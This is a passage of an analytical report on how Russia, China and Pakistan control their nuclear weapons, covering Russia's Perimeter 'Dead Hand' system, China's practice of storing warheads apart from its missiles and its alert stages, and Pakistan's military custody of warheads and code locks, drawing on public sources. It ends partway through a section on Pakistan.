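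That general was Korobushin, who had told the same interviewer nine months earlier that an automatic Dead Hand was "in place". He said that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would set it off, and that nobody would need to push a button. When asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he replied that the system was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

Other Soviet witnesses also disagreed about whether the automatic trigger was deployed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several described it as deployed but reserved for crises. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet side had explored such systems but stopped developing them because it judged them too dangerous and unreliable.

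A Soviet document from 1985 is good evidence that the armed forces had not fielded a fully automated system by then. In a passage published in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis. Belyakov was in a good position to know what existed, and he was writing for colleagues rather than for Washington. He would hardly have complained about neglect if such a system had just entered service. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system has never operated in this mode.

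Surikov is also the more believable of the two main witnesses. He admitted that his own design had failed and named the people who made the decision. Korobushin had a reason to make the Dead Hand sound unstoppable, because he brought it up to show that an American plan to attack Soviet leaders "would have been futile". He may also have been describing the real command rockets and overstating how automatic they were. Neither interview settles the question alone, because the published versions are summaries based on notes.

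Western accounts often overlook this distinction. Blair described a "doomsday machine" in which a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. The Independent reported that Boris Yeltsin had inherited a machine that could trigger a cataclysmic counter-strike after Russia's leaders were dead. The American research organisation RAND defined Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", and treated a false indication from it as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war. A manned reserve post would also operate without real-time commands from the leadership, but its crew could refuse to launch.

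How much that person would decide is unclear. Podvig thinks that someone in the chain of command would still have to assess the situation, but that it is unknown how much autonomy the reserve post has. In Goldmanis's retelling of Hoffman, fairly junior officers in deep concrete bunkers known as "balls" check that the system has been activated, that the leaders are out of contact and that nuclear explosions have occurred. If all three are true, the officers are trained to send the order without question. Goldmanis wonders whether they would obey, since nobody would be left to punish them for refusing.

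### Why a reserve system might let leaders wait

If radars show incoming missiles and the leaders think the warning is probably false, launching would start a nuclear war if they are right. But waiting is also dangerous, because if the missiles are real, the leaders may die before giving an order and the country may lose its chance to retaliate. A reserve system that they trust makes waiting much less dangerous. They can authorise the reserve post to act, wait to see whether anything explodes, and expect retaliation to follow even if they are killed.

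The Russian Nuclear Forces Project describes the Soviet command system as a whole, including the conditional authority it gives to the military, as insurance against both a decapitating strike and a launch based on incomplete information. Nobody has to make an irreversible decision until explosions confirm the attack. According to Goldmanis, the designers also had in mind the elderly and very ill Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union from 1984 to 1985, and wanted a leader in his condition to be able to pass the responsibility to an officer.

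The argument is a good one, but it depends on the leaders trusting their forces to retaliate after an attack. Surikov, who had worked on the command rockets, said that the truly knowledgeable military and civilian leaders did not believe Soviet missiles, launch systems and communications could ride out an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first if war seemed imminent. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system able to launch as soon as it detected an attack. By his figures, satellites gave about 30 minutes' notice, radars confirmed the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. If the missile forces expected to fight this way, Perimeter was a fallback in case a quick launch failed, and may have done little to delay a decision to launch.

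No known false alarm has tested the argument. The 1983 alarm came before Perimeter entered service, and the 1995 one apparently did not lead to a preliminary command.

Critics often object that Perimeter was kept secret. A doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, a point made famous by Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. For this reason, Belyakov wanted the Soviet Union to notify its adversary when it switched the automatic system on. Moscow's silence about its command system weakened Perimeter as a deterrent, since American planners unaware of it could have overestimated what they would gain by killing the Soviet leadership. The secrecy doesn't weaken the argument about waiting, which depends on reassuring Russia's own leaders, who know the system exists.

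Technical failure is a more serious problem. A false launch would require both false evidence of explosions and lost communications, and neither would matter unless the leaders had already authorised the post. That makes an accident in peacetime very unlikely. In a crisis, though, the leaders might already have given that authorisation, and a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could meet both remaining conditions. Khromov thought leaders might dismiss one explosion as an accident, but an explosion in Moscow could kill the people who would make that judgement. Whether the reserve post launched would then depend on how strictly its officers followed their checklist.

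The system could also fail when needed. Goldmanis points out that a command rocket might take half an hour to signal the missiles, and many of them could be destroyed by then.

Advance authorisation is a form of pre-delegation and has the usual drawback of moving the decision to subordinates. Blair compared it to the authority that American commanders held, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The Soviet version appears narrower, because the authority goes to a command post and begins only when leaders grant it. But they would probably grant it along with the preliminary command, which brings the whole force closer to firing. Perimeter may therefore help leaders put off the final decision only after they have taken that step.

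### Present status and Medvedev's 2025 post

The 2001 chapter reported that an updated version, Perimeter-RTs, was in use, with command rockets based on the SS-25 mobile missile. Earlier versions used modified SS-17s and SS-20s. The chapter described Perimeter as a reserve channel that people would activate from the central command post or a reserve one. It also suggested that a very deep command centre under Yamantau mountain in the Urals might be meant to order retaliation if the leadership was lost, though its construction was apparently unfinished in 1997. Blair later wrote that the radio stations near Moscow had become vulnerable and that another site, Kosvinsky, had restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

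Evidence about more recent years is much weaker. Podvig's 2025 paper describes Perimeter mainly as part of the Soviet system, and he infers from geography and the original design that the system still works in much the same way. Outsiders don't know how many command rockets Russia has, where it keeps them or who staffs the reserve post.

Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought the system back into the news in the summer of 2025. He referred to the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" on Telegram during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, according to IntelliNews' *Trump orders nuclear submarine deployment amid escalating dispute with Russia's Medvedev*. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". The order, as quoted in Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*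 (2025), cited Medvedev's "highly provocative statements" in general and did not mention Dead Hand. Trump did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

Three days later the Kremlin played down the move and called for restraint in nuclear rhetoric, according to Shelton (2025), in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thought the American response was useful for deterring Russian nuclear threats, but acknowledged that it was unclear what the order involved. Medvedev's post is not evidence that Russia had activated or changed Perimeter. He was using the name's reputation, which comes more from the popular story than from the system Podvig describes.

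### What would meet the conditions

The requirement for nuclear explosions on Russian territory rules out most of the attacks that a rival might consider short of nuclear war.

| Event | Nuclear explosions in Russia? | Contact with leaders lost? | Could the reserve post launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike on a missile base or a data centre | No | Probably not | No |
| Cyber attack on command links | No | Possibly | No |
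| Conventional strike that kills the leadership | No | Yes | No |
| One nuclear warhead on Moscow | Yes | Probably | Yes, if authorised beforehand |
| Large nuclear attack | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if authorised beforehand and contact is lost |

A cyber attack that also faked the sensor readings might be an exception, and outsiders don't know how well Russia protects those sensors. A more likely danger is that an attack on command links would frighten the leaders into authorising the reserve post, which would remove one safeguard. Perimeter's conditions apply only to the officers acting in the leaders' absence. Leaders who survived a conventional or cyber attack could still order a nuclear response through the ordinary chain of command, and Russia's published doctrine allows this if the attack threatened its ability to retaliate.

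## China: warheads stored apart from launchers, and signs of change

When the Soviet Union put intercontinental missiles in silos in the 1960s, it fitted their warheads straight away and eventually relied on codes. China has had such missiles in silos since the early 1980s but seems to have kept most of its warheads in storage. It is now building about 350 more silos, which is more than the number of silo-based intercontinental missiles Russia operates. The Pentagon believes more than 100 of the new silos already contain missiles. Outsiders don't know whether China will fit warheads to them.

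### From the mountain depot to the missile

The Rocket Force, known until 2016 as the Second Artillery, is the branch of the Chinese military that operates land-based missiles. It has nine numbered bases. Bases 61 to 66 command missile brigades in different parts of the country, and Base 67 is responsible for the warheads. Base 67 has its headquarters in Baoji, in Shaanxi province, and its central depot in the Qinling mountains.

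*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes how a warhead would travel from storage to a missile, drawing on Matthew Bruzzese's study of warhead handling for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. Besides the central depot, each missile base has smaller stores in its area. Each base also has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores, manages and transports the warheads meant for its brigades. This unit would arrange the transfer with a logistics regiment, which may ship the warheads by rail and road. For most brigades, mating warheads to missiles probably happens at base level, but at the three new silo fields the brigade's own personnel probably do it on site.

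The number of warheads at each level is unknown, and it is unclear how Base 67, which is also responsible for the regional stores, shares the work with the missile bases' own units.

This looks a lot like the early Soviet arrangement, except that Base 67 belongs to the Rocket Force, whereas the 12th Main Directorate was separate from the missile forces. A single service therefore has both the warheads and the land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues also describe the depots as controlled by the Central Military Commission, China's top military decision-making body. Both descriptions can be true if Rocket Force soldiers guard the warheads but may release them only on the Commission's order. In that case, distance, paperwork and perhaps codes would hinder a disloyal Rocket Force commander, but there would be no separate organisation like the one that guards Russia's warheads.

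### Who can order an alert

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the Rocket Force directly but runs the army, navy and air force through regional commands. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* (2019), the political scientist Fiona Cunningham traces this difference to 1967 regulations that put the missile force's deployments, manoeuvres and operations under the Commission's direct control. She works mainly from Chinese military textbooks, histories and newspapers, and finds that the leaders on the Commission and on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, must authorise both alerting and using nuclear weapons.

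This appears to require both bodies to agree, but nobody outside China knows how they would reach a decision or whether they would vote. Xi leads both, so such a requirement may restrain him less than it appears to. In a national report for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026, the Chinese government mentioned only "orders of the Central Military Commission".

A launch order would probably go from the Commission's joint command centre to Rocket Force headquarters, then to the missile bases and down to launch companies. Since about 1998 an automated network has allowed headquarters to skip levels, for example if an attack has destroyed a base. If every link to a unit fails, officers can carry the order there in person. Cunningham finds no evidence that Chinese leaders have pre-delegated launch authority in case they are killed, and she describes no system like Russia's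 Perimeter. In her view, these leaders have put strict control ahead of survivability whenever the two conflicted.

The government first described its alert stages publicly in its 2008 defence white paper. Kristensen's *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* summarises three stages, each responding to a level of threat. In peacetime the missiles are "not aimed at any country". Under a nuclear threat, the missile force goes on alert and prepares to counterattack, to deter the enemy from using nuclear weapons. After a nuclear attack, it retaliates. The April 2026 report describes the same three stages and adds that forces normally maintain a "moderate" level of alert, which the Commission can order them to raise.

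Western analysts have reconstructed a more detailed sequence of six stages. The table matches these stages approximately to the official scheme, and its last column is partly inferred.

| Threat in the official scheme | Stages that analysts report | Where the warheads probably are |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standing alert, the day-to-day condition | Mostly in central and regional storage |
| Nuclear threat | Class 3: bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security. Class 2: bases and their air defences go to maximum readiness. Class 1: designated base commanders may launch once a formal order arrives | Moving to the brigades and being mated, though outsiders don't know at which class this happens |
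| Nuclear attack | Preparatory order, with exact timing, then the formal order to launch | On the missiles |

The authority that base commanders receive at Class 1 falls short of pre-delegation because they still need the Commission's formal order. Cunningham counts three alert levels rather than six and notes that reserve and rear command posts are staffed only at the upper two. As far as outsiders know, China has put its nuclear missiles on alert only once, during the 1969 border crisis with the Soviet Union.

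The official scheme presents the alert itself as a deterrent. Chinese leaders might therefore want an adversary to notice some of the preparations, which would make warhead movements harder to interpret during a crisis over AI. The scheme covers nuclear threats and nuclear attacks but doesn't mention a conventional attack on a missile base.

### Codes and crews

Until the 1990s China relied mainly on separate storage to prevent unauthorised launches. Then scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, asked the United States for help with locks, but they received none for PAL-type devices. Cunningham, who takes the episode from a 2001 Washington Post article, thinks China probably went on to develop its own locks, perhaps with Russian help. The request is decent evidence that Chinese weapons scientists wanted locks at the time, but it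 doesn't establish that they got them or which warheads have them today.

In its 2008 white paper, the Chinese government mentioned measures to "avoid unauthorized and accidental launches" but did not describe them. Outsiders don't know whether a Chinese lock is in the warhead or the launch equipment, who holds the codes, or how many attempts it allows.

Cunningham argues that good locks would have made separate storage redundant, and that keeping it anyway is a sign of how much Chinese leaders value strict control. That is plausible, but leaders might also have kept the warheads in depots because they didn't fully trust the locks, or because older warheads never received any.

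Even less is public about crews. Neither Cunningham nor Kristensen and colleagues report a Chinese two-person rule. A force this concerned with control probably has one, but this is a guess. To keep units working after casualties, the Rocket Force teaches soldiers each other's jobs. The driver of a launch vehicle also learns how to launch the missile, and a measurement specialist learns how to command. This strengthens positive control, but it also means more people know how to fire a missile, which makes any code held by higher command more important.

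### How strong is the evidence for separate storage?

The most persuasive evidence comes from the Pentagon, which has little reason to understate the readiness of Chinese forces. In its 2024 report on China's military, it wrote that part of the missile force stays in peacetime status with "separated launchers, missiles, and warheads". Chinese military textbooks and official statements are consistent with this.

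Depots and transport units are weaker evidence than they seem. Russia has both, and still keeps armed missiles in its silos.

There is also a strategic argument for storing warheads separately. Kristensen and colleagues think that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of tension or conventional war, which would give the Rocket Force time to mate its warheads to missiles. They add that no attacker could destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains, so some missiles would survive to retaliate. A government that reasons this way can leave its warheads in storage. This explains why separation would make sense for China, but Chinese leaders may be less confident about their tunnels than foreign analysts are.

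This applies to only part of the force. The same Pentagon report put another "portion" of the units at a heightened state of readiness. Kristensen and colleagues say "moderate" alert could mean that a few units have warheads installed, or that warheads are stored close to the units and the Commission could release them quickly.

### Counting the warheads

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. They say that up to 34 of these may have been deployed, based on reports that China arms missiles in exercises, loads its new silos and sends armed submarines on patrol. SIPRI's definition of "deployed" does not require a warhead to be on a missile, so some of the 34 may not be.

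The estimated warhead total depends partly on the silos. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues, who include both SIPRI authors, could reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the launchers they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They conclude that China must have made many warheads for missiles it is still fielding. If the Pentagon has overestimated the stockpile, much of the apparent evidence for these extra warheads disappears.

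American projections of China's arsenal have been much too high before. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s.

### Exercises, silos and submarines

There is little evidence on whether exercises involve real warheads. In 2024 the Pentagon described "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty" drills, in which a missile brigade assigns one battalion to be ready to launch rapidly. Kristensen and Korda interpret recent Pentagon reports as indicating that a few mobile battalions may now receive warheads during such drills. But soldiers can rehearse almost every step with a dummy warhead, which could not be distinguished from a real one in satellite images.

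Since 2020, China has built three silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, all for solid-fuel missiles that can launch quickly. It is also adding 30 silos for older liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains further south. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 silos in the three fields with DF-31-class missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Asked about the report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not comment on the details and accused the United States of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own forces, The Edge Singapore reported.

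Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading at any of the fields. Crews could have loaded missiles between satellite passes, and US intelligence has better satellites, so the Pentagon's claim may still be right, but the public has no independent confirmation of it.

Even if the Pentagon is right, a loaded silo need not hold a warhead. China could keep a missile in its silo for years with the warhead stored nearby, then install the warhead in a crisis as a signal. The underground construction near the silos may therefore matter more than the loading of missiles. Hami has two underground complexes, finished in 2022 and 2023. At Yumen, tunnelling began in early 2025 beside what appears to be the field's headquarters, and two entrances were visible by March 2026. Kristensen and colleagues think these sites could be warhead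 stores, though they have found no similar sites at Yulin. Storing warheads on site would formally keep them separate from the missiles, but it would remove the long journey from the mountains. Outsiders would lose much of the warning they now expect, and anyone who objected would have less time to do so.

Submarines are the hardest to reconcile with China's practice of storing warheads apart from launchers. China has six Jin-class missile submarines, each with 12 launch tubes. The Pentagon has described their patrols as "near-continuous" since 2021. US officials have told Kristensen and Korda privately that a submarine on patrol may carry nuclear warheads, but none has said so publicly, and the claim is unconfirmed. One fully armed submarine would carry at least 12 warheads, more than a third of the 34 in SIPRI's estimate.

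Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four of China's six missile submarines at their base on Hainan island and the other two at a shipyard in the north, so none was on patrol that day. In a state television film of July 2025, a sailor said that his unit would fire "without hesitation" on receiving the order. Outsiders can infer something about morale from his statement, but not what was in the missile tubes.

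Arming the patrols would be a large change for the Commission, which has historically been reluctant to give warheads to the armed services. If a submerged submarine's radio link failed, an officer could not deliver a written order to it, as one could to a Rocket Force unit. Cunningham thinks this may lead Chinese leaders to consider pre-delegating launch authority, which they have apparently avoided so far on land. Western military officials say privately that their navies already try to track the submarines as if they were armed. If so, China may be getting some of the deterrent benefit of armed patrols without having given up custody of the warheads.

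### Early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon treats the Chinese military term "early warning counterstrike" as similar to launch on warning. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the term's definition, which describes a system in which warning of a missile strike allows China to launch "before an enemy first strike can detonate".

China originally built its command system to retaliate after a nuclear attack rather than launch on warning of one. From 1974 it developed a network to detect nuclear explosions on its own territory, so that leaders could confirm an attack before retaliating. Launching on warning requires several other things to work within half an hour.

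| Requirement | What China appears to have | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that detect a launch early | Probably five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and large radars in the north-east, south-east and north-west | How often they raise false alarms, and whether they cover every launch area |
| Leaders who can decide in minutes | Direct command of the missile force by the Central Military Commission | Who would have to agree, and what happens if Xi is out of reach |
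| A fast route for the order | An automated network that can skip levels of command | Whether codes have to travel with the order |
| Missiles ready to fire | More than 100 loaded silos, if the Pentagon is right | How many of the silos work properly |
| Warheads already on those missiles | Perhaps a few, for short periods | Whether leaders would mate them before a crisis |

The sensors have improved fastest. In 2019 Cunningham wrote that China had no early-warning satellites and would probably need about another decade to get a space-based system working. By the end of 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon was reporting that Chinese satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. If the missile's flight took thirty minutes, China would have about twenty-five minutes left to respond,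 though a missile from a nearby submarine would arrive much sooner. Kristensen and Korda still describe the warning system as under development.

In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. Erickson (2025), a specialist on China's armed forces, counted the launches among the most significant disclosures in the Pentagon's report. The Pentagon took the launches as a sign that China could fire several silo-based missiles rapidly, as an early warning counterstrike would require. The launches are good evidence about the missiles and their crews but poor evidence about the leaders, who presumably knew the test date and did not have to decide in a few minutes whether an alarm was real.

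China's military newspaper reported that during an exercise in November 2021, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The normal drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch instead. The newspaper did not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. If they were nuclear, either the battalion had already received its launch order or a fairly junior officer was praised for ordering a launch without the Central Military Commission's authorization. It seems more likely that the missiles were conventional.

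Kristensen and colleagues doubt that these developments amount to a formal change of posture. China could be preparing to disperse its forces and launch them quickly in a crisis without intending to launch on warning. It could also keep its warheads in storage in peacetime, mate them with missiles when the Commission raises the alert, and only then be able to launch on warning. This arrangement would fit both the official alert scheme and the Pentagon's evidence, and it would explain why China might fill silos with missiles long before it needed warheads for them. A false alarm would then be most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders would be most inclined to believe it.

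### The no-first-use pledge

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Launching on warning is hard to reconcile with that promise because China would have started a nuclear war if the warning were false, although it could argue that the enemy had started it if the warning were correct. Cunningham reports that Chinese strategists disagree about whether such a policy would be consistent with the pledge, and that some think the margin for error is too small.

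The Pentagon doubts China's no-first-use pledge for other reasons. In 2024 it wrote that Beijing "probably would consider" using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. It also thinks China might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack that endangered its nuclear forces or their command system, or that had strategic effects close to those of a nuclear strike.

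Kristensen reported that some Chinese officials have also said privately that China would regard a conventional attack on its nuclear forces as a nuclear attack, so the no-first-use pledge would not limit its response. He found it hard to believe that China would hold back its nuclear weapons if an invader threatened the state's survival. China's published policy contains no such exceptions. Private remarks to foreigners are weak evidence of policy, because officials risk nothing by making them and may intend them to discourage strikes on missile bases.

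Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has departed from its no-first-use pledge, and judge that its threshold for first use is probably high. China's heavy spending on conventional forces supports this judgment, since it gives leaders other ways to fight. Kristensen and colleagues also suggest that a larger arsenal could make leaders less worried about losing it and therefore less likely to overreact. US officials, by contrast, expect a larger arsenal to give China new options for coercion.

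A rival can rely least on China's no-first-use pledge if it attacks China's nuclear forces, which it could do by mistake. Each of the Rocket Force's missile bases commands both conventional and nuclear brigades. The DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can carry either kind of warhead. China has about 300 launchers for it but perhaps only 100 nuclear warheads, and some analysts believe that crews can swap the warheads even after loading the missile onto its launcher. A strike on what looked like a conventional missile unit could therefore hit a nuclear one. Cunningham notes that the command networks for conventional and nuclear missiles appear to have become more separate since the 1990s, which is somewhat reassuring. But she warns that this is hard to confirm from open sources and that China could reverse it.

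### What the purges may do to custody

In July 2023 an anti-corruption investigation led to the removal of the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar, the Communist Party's senior officer in the force. Their replacements came from the navy and the air force. In October Xi's government removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that Miao Hua, who ran the Central Military Commission's political department, came under investigation in November 2024. He Weidong, one of the commission's vice chairmen, was missing from important meetings by early 2025, and the Pentagon presumed that he had been suspended.

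Kristensen and colleagues infer that the purges make it unlikely that China would hand warheads over to the military "under normal circumstances", since a leader who doesn't trust his generals with money is unlikely to trust them with armed missiles. The corruption also affected equipment. US intelligence reportedly found silos with lids that did not work properly, and satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in the spring of 2024, probably for repairs.

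But this is an inference about Xi's state of mind, and other evidence weakens it. Rocket Force soldiers already look after the warheads at Base 67, so keeping warheads in the depots separates them from the missiles but not from a service that Xi distrusts. The purges could also have the opposite effect over time, if Xi comes to trust the officers he has promoted. The Pentagon thinks the investigation probably led the Rocket Force to repair its silos, which would have raised its readiness. Two of the scholars who make the inference also allow, in their SIPRI estimate, that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads. The two judgements are compatible only if those deployments are exceptional. The inference is best treated as a reason to doubt large peacetime deployments, but it gives little reason to doubt that China might deploy a handful of warheads in an exercise or on one submarine.

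The purges could also make a crisis more dangerous. All alerting decisions go through the Commission, and removing its members leaves Xi with fewer experienced people to question a warning or a plan. Those who remain may hesitate to bring him bad news. Reports from lower ranks may also be unreliable. Cunningham cites Chinese media reports that some missile units trained to satisfy their evaluators, for example by postponing exercises until the weather was ideal or their best personnel were available. There is no public evidence that any of this has distorted a nuclear decision.

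Launching on warning would make these weaknesses worse, because a leader would have only minutes to act and would have to rely on officers he may distrust. Separate storage gives him more time but means a lot of work once he orders an alert. If Xi responds to the purges by keeping the warheads in their depots, the Rocket Force will have to move more of them and attach them to missiles during a crisis, possibly under commanders new to their jobs.

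## Pakistan: military custody, code locks and central release

Pakistan, like China, appears to keep its warheads away from its launchers in peacetime. By law, a council under the prime minister decides whether to use the warheads. But soldiers guard them, run the council's secretariat and probably hold the codes, so the council's authority depends heavily on the army's cooperation.

*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the country has about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s. Kristensen and colleagues are less confident in these figures than in their estimates for most other nuclear-armed states. The government has never disclosed the size of the arsenal, and details of how it is handled usually come from retired officials speaking for themselves. The two most useful are Khalid Kidwai, the general who long ran the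 body that manages the arsenal, and Khan, whom Kristensen and colleagues identify as that body's former director for arms control. Because both worked there, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

### Who decides and who holds the warheads

General Pervez Musharraf took power in a coup in October 1999 and announced the National Command Authority four months later. The prime minister now chairs it, and the other civilian members are the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior. Until the recent changes, the military members were the heads of the army, navy and air force and the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff committee, who represented all three services.

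The Authority works through two committees. The Employment Control Committee, with the foreign minister as deputy chairman, approves response options and controls the deployment and use of nuclear forces in a crisis. The Development Control Committee, whose deputy chairman was the chairman of the joint chiefs, oversees the building of weapons and command systems. Khan does not say whether the Authority votes, or whether its five civilians could overrule its four officers.

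The Strategic Plans Division is the Authority's secretariat. An army lieutenant general runs it with more than a hundred officers from the three services. The Division writes the operational plans, manages the budgets, stores the weapons, controls their movements and passes on the Authority's orders. The army, navy and air force each have a strategic force command, which trains the crews and looks after the missiles or aircraft. In peacetime these crews practise with their launchers in garrisons, while the Division's security force guards the warheads elsewhere.

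This division of custody resembles the one between Russia's 12th Main Directorate and its missile crews. But it offers little protection against the army's leaders, because an army general also runs the organisation that guards the warheads.

Khan argues that the military has effective control, and much of his case is historical. By his account, civilians have not had full control since the army overthrew Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in 1977. In July 1993 President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, as he left office after a power struggle, handed all nuclear matters to the army chief. A new prime minister took office that autumn, but the army chief kept control of nuclear policy.

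The law did little to reverse this. Musharraf's 2007 ordinance made the president chairman of the National Command Authority and let the chairman delegate any or all powers to the head of the Strategic Plans Division. Parliament turned the ordinance into the National Command Authority Act in 2010, making the prime minister chairman but keeping the power to delegate. In practice, Khan writes, the prime minister approves proposals that the Division has prepared. A cabinet committee on national security has the same members as the Authority but no comparable staff, so ministers cannot get a second opinion elsewhere. Nawaz Sharif's party promised in 2013 to reform the system but did not do so after winning the election.

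Khan thinks the system works well in peacetime but that civilians have little influence over it. However, he is inferring from politics how a nuclear decision would be made. During the May 2025 conflict with India, officials gave conflicting public accounts of whether the Authority had met.

### From storage to a weapon ready to fire

In 2013 Samar Mubarakmand, a former director of the National Defence Complex, a state weapons organisation, gave the most detailed description of how Pakistan stores its warheads. He said, as quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, that each warhead is kept in three or four parts at three or four locations and is "assembled only at the eleventh hour". Khan also writes that in peacetime Pakistan keeps essential components separate and does not mate its weapons.

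De-mating leaves a complete warhead in a depot, where a thief might take it, whereas splitting the warhead itself means that someone who raided one depot would get only part of a bomb. Splitting is a much stronger precaution, but the evidence for it is poorer because it rests on what a few insiders have said. Analysts with satellite images can find garrisons and possible underground stores, but Kristensen and colleagues often can't tell whether a base has a nuclear role, let alone what is in its bunkers. Mubarakmand's remark is also old. In May 2024 Kidwai, by then an adviser to the Authority, spoke of Pakistan's "operationally ready nuclear capability". That may have been rhetoric for an Indian audience, but a warhead whose parts are kept in four places would not obviously count as operationally ready.

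Nobody has published the steps between storage and launch, but they can be roughly pieced together from Khan's account. The Authority would follow events from the National Command Centre, where officers combine surveillance from the three services. It would order the Strategic Plans Division to move warheads or their parts to secret locations. Specialists would assemble them and fit them to missiles or aircraft. If the Authority then authorised use, the Division would release codes, and someone in the field would enter them into the weapons.

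The order of the middle steps matters most. Khan sets out three things the Authority could do in a crisis.

| Choice in a crisis | What it gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the weapons in storage | The least risk of accident, theft or unauthorised launch | India might destroy the depots, or doubt that Pakistan would act |
| Disperse the parts, and mate them at the launch sites on orders | Safety from accidental launch while the parts are apart | The weapons might not be ready after a surprise attack |
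| Disperse mated weapons with some authority given in advance | Weapons that are ready and harder to find | An unauthorised launch, especially if communications fail |

Khan thinks Pakistan is highly unlikely to rely on the second choice, because Indian surveillance is improving and a war could start suddenly. If he is right, the separation that protects the arsenal in peacetime would end early in a serious crisis, perhaps before any decision to use a weapon. Pakistani planners fear that an Indian attack might follow a terrorist incident with little or no notice, whereas China could expect a period of tension in which to move its warheads.

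Khan expects Pakistan to launch only on explicit orders. Short flight times would make launch on warning difficult, and he also doubts that either Pakistan or India has sensors good enough for it.

In 2012 the Pakistani military announced that it had used a "fully automated" command and control support system during a cruise missile test. According to the announcement, the system gives leaders a current picture of their forces and tracks a missile in flight. The announcement did not mention any ability to launch weapons, such as the automatic launch attributed to Russia's Perimeter.

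### Codes that no outsider has examined

The best-known official assurance is Kidwai's 2006 claim that Pakistani weapons have locks analogous to PALs. Khan calls such codes only "likely". He thinks they are built in at assembly and that a weapon works only after the Authority authorises its use and the Strategic Plans Division releases the codes. He also thinks it "most likely" that two or three people must act together to carry out a launch order.

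Khan writes "likely" about the Division's locks even though he was a director there. His job was arms control, so he may never have needed to know, or he may know and be unable to say. Kidwai's claim needs confirmation from a second insider, and Khan's account does not provide it.

Khan also doubts that Pakistan's technical controls match those the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. This is compatible with Kidwai's statement if the Pakistani device is fairly simple, since "analogous to" a PAL could equally describe a crude lock like the early American ones or a modern device.

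The timing of assembly also affects how much the codes matter. If Mubarakmand is right that technicians assemble a warhead only just before use, a code built in at that stage gives no protection in peacetime, when the safeguard is the separation of the parts. As a crisis grows and technicians bring the parts together, the code must become the main technical barrier, and outsiders know less about it than about Pakistan's other safeguards.

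In Khan's account, the Authority makes the decision and the Division releases the codes. He describes no device that would give the prime minister a physical role in the release, such as holding half of a code. The Division would then have both the warheads and the means to unlock them, and its obedience to the Authority would rest on law and discipline. Blair raised the same concern about the Russian General Staff, though it does not guard the warheads.

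No outsider has verified whether the locks exist, which weapons have them, how many people know the codes, whether crews follow a two-person rule or whether Pakistan stores components at separate sites. American statements deal mostly with theft and extremism, and do not show whether a Pakistani officer with a complete warhead could arm it. US officials were once fairly confident about the arsenal's security but became more worried after Pakistan introduced short-range weapons. The Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize warheads if Pakistan lost control of them. In 2018 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Pakistan was taking steps to improve security, and the agency has not publicly expressed concern since. President Biden expressed concern in October 2022, citing a lack of "cohesion", and the Pakistani government angrily rejected the remark.

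### Nasr and authority given in advance

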